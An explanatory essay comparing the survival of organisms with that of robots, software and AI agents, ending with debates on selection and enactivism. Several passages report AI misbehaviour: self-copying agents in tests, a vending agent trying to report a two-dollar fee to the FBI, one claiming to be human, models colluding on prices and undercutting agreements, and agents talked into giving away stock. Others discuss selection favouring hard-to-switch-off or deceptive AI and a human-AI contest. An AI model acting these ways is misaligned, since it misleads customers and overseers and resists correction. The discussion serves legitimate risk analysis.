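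Organisms depend on others too, so the fair comparison is between the whole network that supports organisms and the whole network that supports machines. Today only the living network can run without people. A rat cannot make grain and would starve without plants, but the plants grow without rats looking after them. If people disappeared, grass would go on growing, but power stations and chip factories would stop.

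### Robots that adapt, eat and grow

Engineers have tried to give robots several of the abilities that organisms use to survive, including the ability to carry on after an injury. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk when it lost a leg.

Most of the work happens before the injury. A computer simulates the undamaged robot and searches for gaits that use the legs in different ways. It stores about 13,000 of them in a map, along with the speed that each should reach. After an injury the robot doesn't work out what is broken. It tries the gait with the best predicted speed, measures the result and corrects its predictions for similar gaits. If *P*(*x*) is the map's prediction for a gait *x*, and the robot has tried one gait *a* and measured a speed *y*, the new prediction is roughly

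*P*(*x*) + *k* × (*y* − *P*(*a*)),

where *k* runs from 0 for gaits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For example, suppose the robot tries a gait that should reach 30 centimetres a second but only manages 10. A very similar gait (*k* = 0.9) with a predicted speed of 28 now falls to 10. A very different one (*k* = 0.1) with a predicted speed of 25 falls only to 23, so the robot tries that next. It stops when it has found a gait that is nearly as good as the best remaining prediction.

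In the experiments, the robot took less than two minutes to find a way to walk with a missing or broken leg. A robot arm with jammed joints also relearned how to put a ball in a bin. This adaptation makes the robots robust, but it doesn't repair the damage. Each new injury leaves the walking robot with fewer good gaits in its map, and eventually there are none.

Other robots can survive losing large pieces. Yu, Kriegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built walking robots from modules that each have their own motor, battery and computer. The machines can withstand damage that would disable other legged robots, because any module that comes off is still a working robot. A person can also repair them quickly by attaching a new module.

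Wyder and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built robots that could add parts to themselves. The robots are made of bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. Loose bars crawled together into flat shapes, which could fold up into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedral robot picked up another bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Robots could also replace a bar that had a dead battery with a fresh one.

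The comparison with metabolism is only partly right. An animal breaks its food down into small molecules and builds almost any tissue from them, whereas these robots can use only bars that people have already built, fitted with motors and electronics, and charged.

Attempts to build machines that feed or copy themselves have also depended on outside help. In 2010 researchers in Bristol tested EcoBot-III, a robot that took in liquid food and got electricity from the bacteria that digested it. It ran for seven days in an arena that dispensed the food. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that changes its own battery, but it takes the new one from a charging station that people installed. RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, could print about half of its own parts, not counting screws. People had to supply the motors and circuits and assemble the copy.

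Each project supplies one of the abilities on Yamakawa's list under favourable conditions. A rat needs all the corresponding abilities at once, since an animal that heals but can't feed itself will die.

### Programs that outlive their machines

Software has a great advantage over organisms because people can copy it exactly. A child has around 70 mutations that neither parent has, but a copied file normally has no errors, and a computer can check this in seconds. People can also restore a lost program from a backup, which they cannot do with a dead animal. They can even stop a running program, store it for ten years and restart it from the same point.

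Keeping several copies of a file protects it very well as long as someone replaces the copies that fail. Suppose a company keeps a file on three disks, each with a 1.5% chance of failing in a year, and replaces a failed disk within a day on average. If the failures are independent, the company will lose all three copies about once in 13 billion years. If nobody replaces the disks, the last copy will be gone after about 120 years on average, and in practice sooner, because disks wear out.

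The figure of 13 billion years is meaningless as a forecast because the company could go bankrupt or delete the file by mistake, and either event would affect all the copies at once.

A file can also last longer than the machines that read it. In 1986 the BBC published a new Domesday Book, a portrait of Britain with photographs and text from about a million people, on special video discs. By around 2000 the original Domesday Book, from 1086, was still readable, but hardly any working players for the discs remained, and specialists had to write software that imitated the old computer. A language model's weights could become unreadable in the same way.

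Some programs have spread and lasted even though almost everyone wanted them gone. Conficker, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between computers), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security researchers soon took over the internet addresses from which it was meant to receive orders, and its makers abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. A comparison of countries in the paper showed that national centres for cleaning up infected computers had made no visible difference.

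The Conficker worm is perhaps the closest that software has come to living wild. Its makers released several improved versions and then stopped, but it survived without maintenance even though many people were trying to remove it. It still depended on unintended human upkeep, because it survived only on computers that their owners kept plugged in and repaired for other reasons, much as rats in a grain store depend on people storing grain. Unlike a rat population, it could not adapt on its own, and it slowly disappeared as people replaced their old computers.

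Digital organisms can change. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Tierra introduced random errors, and when its memory filled up, it deleted mostly the oldest programs and those that made mistakes. New programs soon evolved without Ray writing them. Among them were parasites, some with only 45 instructions, that lacked the code for copying and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Later, some hosts evolved to resist the parasites, and others evolved to exploit them.

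Avida, a later system, let researchers run such evolution as a controlled experiment. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, gave extra processing time to programs that could carry out logical operations. The hardest operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only this operation, it evolved in none of 50.

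In another Avida experiment, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) had fast-copying programs compete with slower ones that were more robust to mutations. The fast programs won when mutations were rare, but the slower ones could win when mutations were common. So natural selection can produce robustness in software as well as in organisms.

None of these organisms could have lived outside its simulated computer. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that they would not work on ordinary machines, and he wrote the rules about memory and death. In both systems, the organisms faced only the dangers that the programmers had included. Power cuts were not among them, so no organism could evolve a defence against one. Without a backup, a power cut would erase even a population that had evolved for a million generations.

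A language model that copied itself would have more options than Conficker or a Tierran program. In tests, some AI agents have copied themselves to other computers, but the copies still needed hardware that people power and repair.

### A long task is not a long life

AI agents now work on tasks for hours or days, which can look like a kind of tenacity. The most widely quoted measure of these agents is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent can keep running. METR times human experts on software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then has the agent try the same tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.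 Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person a week may keep an agent busy for much less than a week.

The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test was almost too easy for the models. METR published a harder set of tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

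The trend in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

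For survival, how reliably an agent succeeds matters more than how difficult its tasks are. A rat that meets a cat every night and escapes 99% of the time will live for about a hundred nights. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, which had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With these two points, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is about

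1 / (1 + (*t*/12)^(2/3)).

This formula gives a 31% chance of success on a 40-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task could take a person no more than about 45 seconds. The 45-second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks. But the figure gives an idea of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

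The same numbers show that agents fail differently from worn machines. If an agent had a constant risk of failing for each hour a task would take a human, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. The measured 80% horizon is less than half that. METR's results for an earlier model, GPT-5, suggest why. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore come from tasks the model can't do at all, where retrying or running a spare copy won't help.

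METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In the November tests, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of them good enough, though one by Claude Opus 5.5 came close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published data on work inside the companies. Faisal gives Naam's results for an 80% success rate as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam takes this as evidence that the charts mislead, but both sets of numbers can be right, because METR's tasks are well-defined problems with automatic checks, while the company data covers messy jobs in the middle of someone else's project, which are more like work in uncontrolled environments.

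### Agents that run a business

Running a business resembles survival more than solving a programming task does, because the agent has to stay solvent day after day and an early mistake can ruin it later. The company Andon Labs built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee.

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, described the first version in 2025. The best models made a profit on average, but nearly every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically, the model assumed a delivery had arrived when it had not, or forgot an order, and then never recovered. In one run, a Claude model decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee of two dollars, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The collapses were not clearly connected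 with when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Models have since become much steadier. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model starts with $500, and its score is the average of five runs. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the models were staying in business but earning far less than they could have.

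In August 2026 Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on a simulated street in San Francisco. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email each other and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

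Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs describes, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blazer and tie.

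In a later trial in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that journalists had talked the agent into giving away its stock. The second agent gave little protection, presumably because similar arguments worked on both. The simulation had given the models practice with dishonest suppliers but not with reporters trying to trick them.

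By 2026 Andon Labs was giving AI agents whole businesses to run. In Stockholm it gave an agent called Mona the lease of a café, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong business after two weeks. In San Francisco an agent called Luna manages a shop with human employees, and in August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy on lateness and that someone had to remind it. Forgetting is still a problem, though forgetting a policy does less damage than believing that the FBI should investigate a two-dollar fee.

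Mona and Luna have no bodies, so they pay people to carry the boxes and make the coffee. In principle, an agent could pay for its own upkeep in the same way. If it earned more than its computing cost, it could rent servers and leave the owner to worry about power and spare parts. Most people in cities similarly buy food that they could not grow. The arrangement would end if people refused to sell, or if the servers' owners had no working power stations to buy from, but it would make an agent much harder to cut off from the resources it needs than a program that depends on one company's goodwill. Luna does not yet earn enough to do this. Its shop was losing money fast, and a visitor in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful for sale.

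## Does tenacity win when organisms compete with something more intelligent?

A more intelligent opponent can look for weak points and change its method when the first one fails, unlike drought, wear or power cuts.

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski thinks that people overrate this advantage. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, he argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a machine far more intelligent than people could take over the world. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. Einstein could have tried to force his cat in, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have done well against him. Even armed groups can fail, as when Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus in the 1930s and the birds scattered and survived.

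The real cull was smaller than Ceglowski's joke about an "Emu War" suggests. In November 1932 about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat in Western Australia, and the army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns. The emus split into small groups and ran out of range. After about five weeks the major reported 986 kills for 9,860 bullets, which is suspicious because it is exactly ten bullets per bird. Farmers with rifles did much better, claiming more than 57,000 bounties in six months in 1934, and they later built fences. They wanted to save their wheat, so they had no reason to kill every emu.

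King Island and Kangaroo Island each had its own kind of dwarf emu. The birds had nowhere to escape on such small islands, and both kinds died out within a few decades of the first sealers' arrival. The emu example therefore shows that intelligence can fail when the effort is small and the prey has half a continent to hide in.

### Seventy years of poisoning cockroaches

German cockroaches are a better example for Ceglowski's side, because people have tried hard to kill them since the 1940s. *Status and Mechanism of Insecticide Resistance in German Cockroach* (Rahayu, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 102 studies and found resistance to 60 insecticides in 23 countries. The insecticide chlordane went on sale in 1947, and by 1953 cockroaches in Corpus Christi, Texas, could survive more than 100 times the dose that killed ordinary ones.

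*Rapid evolutionary responses to insecticide resistance management interventions by the German cockroach* (Fardisi, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly cockroaches can evolve resistance to insecticides. The researchers tested cockroaches from two housing complexes, one in Indianapolis and one in Danville, Illinois, against 14 insecticides and chose products that the cockroaches resisted least. Then, for six months, they treated some buildings with a single insecticide, abamectin, and others with a rotation of products or a mixture.

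Trap counts fell to near zero only in the Indianapolis apartments that the researchers treated with abamectin alone. To measure resistance, the researchers bred cockroaches from the survivors and exposed the offspring to a dose that kills 99% of a non-resistant strain. No Indianapolis cockroaches survived this dose of abamectin before the trial, but between 50% and 71% did afterwards. In Danville, 16% were resistant from the start, and no treatment reduced cockroach numbers. The researchers had no untreated apartments for comparison, so the laboratory results are stronger evidence than the trap counts.

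Resistance can spread this fast because the poison kills most of the competition. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cockroaches are resistant, and that a treatment kills 10% of those and 99% of the rest. This leaves 90 resistant cockroaches and 99 ordinary ones, so the resistant share rises from 1% to 48%. If the offspring are as resistant as their parents, a second treatment raises it to 99%.

People can respond by switching poisons. *Efficacy of Gel Bait Insecticides with Different Modes of Action* (2026) reports that several baits still worked on Turkish cockroaches that resisted pyrethroids, a common group of sprays. Boric acid also met little resistance in Fardisi and colleagues' trial. This is closer to a stalemate than a victory for the cockroach. German cockroaches also depend on people, since they live almost entirely in human buildings and, in cold places, would probably die out soon after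 the heating went off.

### Mammoths and smallpox

Large mammals did much worse. After people reached Australia and the Americas, most kinds of very large animal there died out, including mammoths, ground sloths and giant relatives of the wombat. Researchers disagree about how much climate change contributed, especially in the Americas, where many of the extinctions came at the end of the last ice age. But many of these lineages had survived earlier swings in climate. Africa also lost far fewer large animals, and there they had long lived alongside humans.

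A small number of hunters can destroy a species that breeds slowly. Suppose a population of a million mammoths would grow by 3% a year without hunting, and hunters kill 4% a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year, which is hard to notice from one year to the next. After a thousand years, about 43 mammoths are left. This can happen even if the hunters don't want the mammoths gone and don't know they are disappearing.

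The smallpox virus reproduced much faster than any mammal and killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, but people still eradicated it. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. If each case would infect five people when nobody is immune, the disease dies out once more than 80% of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. Where health workers couldn't vaccinate that many, they looked for people with the rash and vaccinated everyone around them.

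The smallpox virus infected only humans, nearly every case was visible, and survivors did not go on carrying it, so it could not persist unnoticed. Although it passed to a new person about every two weeks, it never evolved a way around the vaccine. Its only known stocks are now in one American and one Russian laboratory, and it will last only as long as people choose to keep them.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. They attribute this dominance to intelligence, especially collective intelligence. But the figure covers only mammals, and bacteria outweigh all animals together many times over. It also counts cattle on the human side, though cattle have become much more numerous by being useful to people, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

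### A victory that needs upkeep

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals. Its maggots eat the flesh, and an untreated animal usually dies. According to *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026), a female mates only once in her life, so she has no offspring if her mate is sterile. People exploit this weakness by breeding sterile flies by the million in factories and dropping them from aircraft over infested areas.

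Suppose there are *N* wild males and *S* sterile ones, equally good at finding mates. A female's chance of a fertile mating is *N*/(*N* + *S*). If the wild population would otherwise multiply by five in each generation, the number of wild males in the next one is

5*N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*).

If there are a million wild males at the start and nine million sterile males are released in every generation, the wild males fall to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and zero. The method becomes more effective as the flies become rarer, whereas an insecticide kills roughly the same share however few are left. But the method fails abruptly if too few sterile males are released. With only three million per generation, the wild males increase to 1.25 million and then to 1.8 million, and each release achieves less than the one before.

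Officials considered the fly eradicated from the United States in 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026), but *Flesh-eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports 95,000 American cases in 1972. The campaign eventually pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. From the early 2000s, a joint American and Panamanian agency held it there by dropping sterile flies every week over the jungle between Panama and Colombia.

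That barrier failed in early 2023. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) describes a slow response. The plant in Panama took 19 months to raise output from 20 million to 100 million flies a week, while elections, late funding and bureaucracy delayed new plants elsewhere. In *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (2026), Saltman also blames organised crime. By October 2026, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 animal cases.

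The first American case of this outbreak came on 3 June 2026, in Texas. Charles reports more than 100 cases in November, over half of the total so far. Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies is holding back the response. Panama and Mexico produce about 150 million a week, compared with 500 million during the 1960s campaign. A new plant in Texas should produce up to 300 million more a week after it opens in April 2027.

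Reuters' account gives no sign that the flies outsmarted anyone or evolved resistance. People already knew how to beat them, but the barrier needed new sterile flies every week for as long as screwworms lived in South America. A victory like this depends on upkeep, as a data centre does. Routine smallpox vaccination, by contrast, could stop because no smallpox was left outside laboratories.

### Learning faster than evolution

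The soldiers who failed against the emus were presumably about as intelligent as the health workers who defeated smallpox, but they had a much weaker motive, because the emus threatened some wheat while smallpox could kill anyone. The last survivors are also usually the most expensive to find, so people give up early when the motive is weak and the hiding places are good.

Generation time matters most when an organism has to evolve its defence. *Resistance development characteristics of reared German cockroach* describes an experiment in which cockroaches became about 22 times as resistant to an insecticide over 23 generations. Cockroaches can produce that many generations in six or seven years, while humans would need about six centuries.

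People don't have to wait for their genes to change because they can pass on what they learn. Edward Jenner tested vaccination in 1796. Others later worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it would survive tropical heat, and how to give it with a simple forked needle. No single person could have invented all this. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well, because the explorers lacked their knowledge of food. Ceglowski's examples of Hawking and Einstein leave out this accumulated knowledge, which is the main reason humans dominate other animals.

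In a contest with a more intelligent AI, humans would resemble mammoths more than cockroaches because they are large, easy to find and slow to breed. Copies of an AI system could also share whatever one of them learned. But people live almost everywhere, share knowledge through their own culture, and control the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. Some people would probably survive even a determined attack. They could survive without being in control, though, just as emus are still common in Australia but people decide where to build fences.

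### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection could give AIs a motive to compete with people even if no developer intended it. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection operates: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones.

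Hendrycks adds that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour does not require intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does not understand what it is doing when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

If a company has, for instance, one AI agent that is easy to switch off and another that its daily operations depend on, it is more likely to switch off the first, so agents like the second will spread. An agent that avoids getting caught breaking the law also has more options than one that never breaks it. Companies may prefer safer agents, but Hendrycks expects those that insist on them to be at a competitive disadvantage. He also expects AI to evolve very quickly, because software can go through many generations while humans go through one.

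The mathematics behind this is the Price equation. If copies are faithful, it reduces to

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average of *w*),

where *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies that each individual leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Let *z* be 1 for agents that are hard to switch off and 0 for the rest, and suppose that half the agents are of each kind. If the hard ones leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave one, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of *w* is 1.1. The share of hard ones therefore rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round, and to about 97% after twenty.

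If buyers prefer agents that are easy to switch off, the covariance is negative and the same equation predicts that agents that are hard to switch off will almost disappear. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this point. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Biologists call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, copy and withdraw.

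Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also includes some fairly innocent behaviour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes in the same way, as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders. A trait that spreads because people like it need not make its owner seek power.

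They don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators set strict rules. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems for aggression just as some people breed fighting dogs.

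Boudry and Friederich's reply is weakest on deception. They quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which is a problem for their argument because a developer may not see that a model is hiding something, whereas a breeder can see that a dog bites. They answer that a model would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so selection cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But the first such model could arise by accident in training, as a resistant cockroach arises by mutation, and selection could then spread the trait.

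They also doubt that such a trait could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. That depends on whether tests can detect the trait and whether it helps a system spread. Suppose that 2% of the agents that pass a developer's tests have a harmful trait that the tests miss. If the trait has no effect on how often people copy an agent, the share stays at 2%. If agents with the trait leave 20% more copies than the others in each round, their share reaches 44% after twenty rounds.

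Hendrycks is therefore right if harmful traits help AI systems to spread and people either can't detect those traits or would lose too much by rejecting them. Boudry and Friederich are right if people control the copying, can see the traits that matter, and have rules that stop careless companies from winning. Insecticides show the danger of partial control. People choose which cockroaches to poison but not which ones breed, so cockroaches become harder to kill. AI developers have much more control, closer to a dog breeder's, but a safety test that removes only the faults it can detect works a little like an insecticide, because the faults it misses remain.

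An AI system "goes feral" when it copies itself and competes for computing power without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that many generations of this would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that a very intelligent AI might design its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection, though nothing guarantees that its designs would be good for people. With today's technology, a feral AI would still depend on people's computers, as the Conficker worm did.

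## Must a system keep itself alive in order to be intelligent?

Today's AI systems rely on people for their upkeep. Some philosophers and biologists think this dependence limits what the systems can understand as well as how long they last. In their view, nothing matters to a system that never has to work for its own existence, so nothing means anything to it and it cannot be truly intelligent. If they are right, machines lack both tenacity and intelligence because they do not have to keep themselves going.

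Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Words like "matters" suggest feelings, but a system might have either feelings or the ability to reason well without having the other.

### From metabolism to meaning

The philosopher Hans Jonas compared animals with a torpedo that steers towards its target. Both seem to have a goal, but a torpedo still exists when it is in storage, while an animal must keep breathing and digesting to exist. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote his conclusion that an organism is "concerned in existing". Jonas saw metabolism, the chemical activity by which a body renews itself, as the source of all value. An organism does not depend on any particular atoms, but it dies if the supply of new ones stops.

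In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this idea more precise. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. The standard example is a cell. Its metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars and gets its walls and machines from other firms.

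Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity as a second condition. Self-production alone only separates what kills a system from what doesn't, so everything it survives is equally good for it. An adaptive system can tell whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and can change course. Suppose a bacterium has 60 units of energy, loses 5 an hour and dies at 10, so it has ten hours left. If it can detect the loss and swim towards sugar, sugar is better for it than plain water long before the ten hours are up. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the rest of the metabolism, and that more complex behaviour requires a nervous system.

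These ideas became part of enactivism, the view that an organism creates a world of meaning through its own activity. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn against treating enactivism as the same thing as the theory of autopoiesis, because its main ideas extend that theory and perhaps depart from it. As an argument about machines, the view goes like this:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing its own parts.
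2. Because it perishes if it stops, it has a goal of its own, which is to go on existing. Events can therefore be good or bad for it.
3. If it can also sense that it is getting closer to death and act to prevent this, different things around it have different meanings for it.
4. A system that does not produce and regulate itself in this way has no goals of its own and finds no meaning in its surroundings.
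5. Cognition is the activity of finding such meaning.
6. Intelligence requires cognition.
7. Therefore, a system that does not keep itself alive cannot be intelligent.

Froese and Ziemke supply the first five steps and adapt the definition of cognition from the philosopher Evan Thompson. They mainly want to explain natural minds, and they say the limits they find in AI might not matter to an engineer.

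The argument ties intelligence to self-maintenance under threat, which is not quite the same as tenacity. The system must be mortal, so a machine that could never break down would fail the test because it would have nothing to lose. An organism doesn't have to find its own food, however. A hospital patient on a ventilator depends heavily on outside care but still rebuilds her own cells.

The inference from mortality to purpose is hard to defend. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it would be odd to say that the wax matters to the flame. An enactivist can answer that a flame does not make its own boundary or regulate itself, but this only rules out the flame and does not explain why a boundary and regulation would create a purpose. Froese and Ziemke concede in a note that the link is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by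 how coherent the resulting theory is. *Living systems*, a critique based on the original autopoietic theory, argues that organisms' interactions with their surroundings do not justify enactivists' talk of purposes. Barrett finds that enactivists have not made clear what value is, even after adding adaptivity.

The argument depends mostly on how cognition is defined. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a different definition, under which a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit. A robot that keeps moving around a table without falling off would qualify, although it doesn't make its own parts. Froese and Ziemke object that the experimenter chose the limit. If the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes no difference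 to the robot. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that the robot is bad at avoiding the edge.

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) gives nearly the opposite definition of general intelligence, "work on command", which a machine that only ever pursued other people's goals could meet. Choosing between these definitions doesn't change what any machine can do. The argument that intelligence requires a system to keep itself alive needs evidence that a system which doesn't will fail at some part of high-level intelligence, such as planning or science.

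### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) try to show that there is such a limit. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an agent's surroundings offer it, good or bad. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts.

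They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because the uses depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. One use also doesn't follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it will open a coconut. They say an algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules it starts with, so it can never find a use that these don't already contain. Organisms find new uses all the time, and general intelligence requires this ability. They conclude that no algorithm can have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot.

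An algorithm might still be able to find the uses even if, as is plausible, nobody can list them. Nobody can list every future spam email, but a spam filter can catch one with new wording because it calculates a score from the words in the message. Similarly, a program that could simulate weight, hardness and shape might try hitting a coconut against an engine block, even if nobody had told it that engine blocks open coconuts.

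Roli and colleagues would reply that this use was already implicit in the program's categories, so it isn't new. By that standard, it's unclear that people discover anything new either, since every idea is a pattern of activity in a brain that works by fixed physical laws. Roli and colleagues also seem to use "deductive" in two senses. A learning program follows exact rules at each step, but its conclusions about the world can go beyond its data and be wrong, as a person's generalisations can.

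One of their own examples shows why the starting categories matter less than they suggest. A puzzle from the coffee room of a mathematics department looks like algebra but is about the closed loops in the digits' shapes, such as the two in an 8. A program that receives only the values of the numbers can't discover the loops. A program that receives a picture of the puzzle has the loops in its input, even if no programmer thought of counting them.

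Their robot example raises a more practical difficulty. A robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block may need several actions in the right order, and none of the early ones looks like progress. Suppose it needs five actions and has 20 options each time. Without feedback along the way, it might have to search all 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences. If it could tell after each action whether it was on the right track, it would need at most 100 tries. The search is hard but not impossible for an algorithm, and an animal faces the same problem. Knowing something about hard objects and brittle shells would help both.

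Roli and colleagues also cite simulated evolution as evidence that algorithms are limited. In Avida, the system in which programs evolved logical operations, the organisms could only exploit food sources that the programmers had set up, and such simulations tend to stop producing greater complexity. But Avida's world is also tiny, so the cause could instead be how little there was to find.

Mathematics is a better test. Roli and colleagues quote the mathematician William Byers, who wrote that mathematical creativity "does not come out of algorithmic thought". Language models, which are algorithms, have since proved theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. Either proving such theorems doesn't need the kind of creativity Byers had in mind, or algorithms can have it.

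Roli and colleagues concede that computers may be able to model most of what an organism does, and that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. They say this process would never end. But an organism never finishes learning either, and a program that learns can extend its own model.

They have two further reasons for denying that AI systems are agents. One is that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. A forum discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, includes the reply that this is just a way of talking about memory, and that language models have plenty of memory in their weights and in the text they are working on. The reply answers the point about history, but not the claim that organisms, unlike models, build the internal organisation that holds their memory.

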